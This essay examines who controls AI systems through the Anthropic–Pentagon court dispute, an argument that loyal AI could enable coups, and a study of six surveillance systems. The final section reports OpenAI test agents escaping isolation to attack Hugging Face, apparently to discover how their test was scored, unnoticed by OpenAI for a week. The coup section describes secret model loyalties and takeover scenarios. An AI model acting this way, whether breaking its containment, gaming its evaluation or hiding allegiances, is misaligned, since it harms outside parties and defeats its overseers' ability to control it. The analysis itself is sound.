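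a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, from an investment firm's newsletter, imagines that a private company invented the atomic bomb in 1945. It offers President Truman two bombs, but only with a switch that disarms them over cities, and it keeps an arsenal of its own without that limit. Winner thought the bomb required a strict chain of command, and the story asks who should be at the top of it. It makes a fair democratic point, since nobody elected Anthropic's managers. But Anthropic had no such switch in the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems, and the government could buy other companies' models, whereas the imaginary Truman has only one supplier.

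### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allowed.

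By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Lin also doubted that officials had feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the military. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, because it did not want judges to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal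 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

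The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws, and the Washington majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions. But the Washington ruling could affect other developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic claims that the ruling presumptively applies to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. That is probably too strong, because the judges also relied on the unresolved dispute over permitted uses, and a developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms gives it much less reason to worry.

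Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

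### A supplier against a state

Anthropic's refusal does not seem to have stopped any military operation. The Pentagon used Claude to support American forces in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract or to train a less restricted model, but it did not control the copies the military already had. The Defense Production Act might have let the government overcome that refusal too, but Hegseth did not carry out his threat to invoke it.

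Competition weakened Anthropic's position further. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Claude in its classified work, about seven months after the ban.

The government was more flexible about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began to deploy it in April, according to news reports that Lin cites. Michael later called Mythos a separate national security matter because of its particular abilities. A maker's power over a state thus seems to depend on whether the state can get something as good elsewhere. If only one company could make the best models, a state would find its refusal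 much harder to ignore.

The state's strongest leverage was its influence over Anthropic's other customers, since Hegseth's original order would have made every military contractor choose between the company and the Pentagon. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* stresses that this is the company's own estimate. The same article reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. A tank maker could hardly defy its government this way, because it has few other lawful customers. Civilian demand gave Anthropic the means to refuse, though it also needed a court to block Hegseth's wider order.

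### Seizing power without soldiers

A model's trained refusals may matter even more if AI takes over work that soldiers and officials do now, because people in those jobs can refuse orders too. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Their argument has four main premises:

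1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.
2. AI systems may become able to do most of what those people do, including fighting, administration and planning.
3. Such systems could be made loyal to one person or a small group.
4. A few people may control the most capable systems.

If all four hold, a handful of people could take over a country without persuading anyone else to help, and by Andreski's theory they would have little reason to share power afterwards. Davidson and colleagues are writing about systems much more capable than today's, and they are particularly worried about three situations. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems that openly obey him. Someone inside a developer might give a model a secret loyalty that tests fail to reveal, or a small group might keep the best systems for itself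 and use them to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons.

An example with invented figures shows why replacing people with AI could matter. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, any one of whom can stop it by refusing, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others decide. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. Suppose instead that 20 copies of a single model replace them, with a 10 per cent chance that its developer trained it to refuse. All the copies will do the same thing, so the coup has a 90 per cent chance of going ahead. If the 20 are four copies each of five models from independent developers, the chance falls to 59 per cent.

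Real officers influence one another, and a coup can often survive one refusal, so these figures exaggerate the protection that people provide. But the figures help explain why Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to use AI from more than one developer. They also propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order, and put the same rule into government contracts. They want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, and developers to protect models from tampering by their own senior staff. To prevent a small group from having the best systems to itself, they recommend that developers share access with several independent bodies and publish what their models can do.

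The second premise is the most doubtful for the near future. People still have to occupy buildings, guard prisoners and repair machines, because robots cannot yet do this reliably. Even Ukraine's drone units, which need fewer soldiers at the front, depend on pilots and mechanics. The fourth premise requires a large lead. If rival developers are only months behind, a legislature or an opposing part of the army could use nearly equal systems to resist. A lead of a few months could still be long enough for a quick coup, especially if the plotters kept their best model secret.

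The proposed refusals raise the same question as the dispute over Claude. A model that won't help with a coup has to recognise one, and in a real constitutional crisis both sides may claim to be the lawful government. Whoever writes the rule therefore gains some power over the outcome. If the developer writes it alone, officials can object, as Hegseth did, that a private company is limiting an elected government. A president may be able to set it aside if the government is its only author. Public rules that a legislature approves and outsiders test would be better than either, though a president could still order engineers to remove them.

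### Who controls six existing systems

Davidson and colleagues rely on people to refuse where machines would not, but people who work with AI systems do not always use that power. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems at ten stages, from the first idea to current use:

| System | Country | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Tracking cars by their number plates |
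| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying military targets in Gaza |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | China | Policing in Xinjiang |
| Sfera | Russia | Facial recognition in the Moscow metro |

Keeping people in the chain of command protects nobody if they have no time to think. The Israeli army's Lavender system had an error rate of about 10 per cent, and the army said that analysts checked each target. But investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues describe analysts who spent only 20 seconds on each target and checked only whether the target was male. Those analysts had the authority to reject a target, but the army expected them to work fast.

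Sania and colleagues defined centralisation by how far executive authorities control or influence a system and how many data sources feed into it. They rated IJOP and Sfera as the most centralised. Sfera began as a way to pay metro fares, but by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters before major holidays, when no protest had begun. A Russian law on biometric data exempts police and security services from its limits.

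Flock Safety's network was the most fragmented. Businesses, residents' associations and private citizens own the data from their cameras and can share it informally with police, which gives federal agencies a way around state laws. Police must record a reason for each search, but many of the reasons they give are too vague to audit, and the company cannot detect misuse by its customers. Responsibility is divided among so many parties that reformers have trouble finding anyone who can fix or shut down the whole network.

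Sania and colleagues found that similar features enable repression in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly. They concluded that centralised and fragmented systems can both serve authoritarian practices, but they do not show that the two are equally dangerous. The study has only six cases, relies on public sources in English, and leaves the features that might restrain abuse for later work. Its definition of centralisation also combines features that do not always occur together. For example, Flock Safety is a private company with many separate customers, but its network connects to a national FBI database.

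The systems could do harm without advanced AI. IJOP collects an enormous amount of data about Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, but it uses simple rules to decide whom to flag for detention. In Amsterdam, developers found before SlimmeCheck's full launch that it wrongly flagged applications from non-Dutch citizens more often than others. City officials then shut it down, making it the only one of the six systems that its operators have formally dismantled. Its design and testing were also the most open to outsiders.

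### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) worked together to break into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had tried to isolate them from one another and from the outside world. It had built the models, was running them itself and could switch them off, so in principle it had more control over them than Anthropic ever had over the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

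Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. METR, an independent organisation that investigated it, concluded that it seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, when Hugging Face had already made it public. OpenAI had the power to switch the agents off, but this was no use while it didn't know what they were doing.

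Better isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents inside the test, so the company could reasonably blame poor security. But it needed the isolation because it could not count on the agents to stay within their task. That unreliability also makes the third premise about AI coups less certain, because a plotter could not be sure that his systems would do only what he ordered. Citizens could take little comfort from this. Unlike the Soviet troops who refused to attack their own parliament in 1991, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their test.
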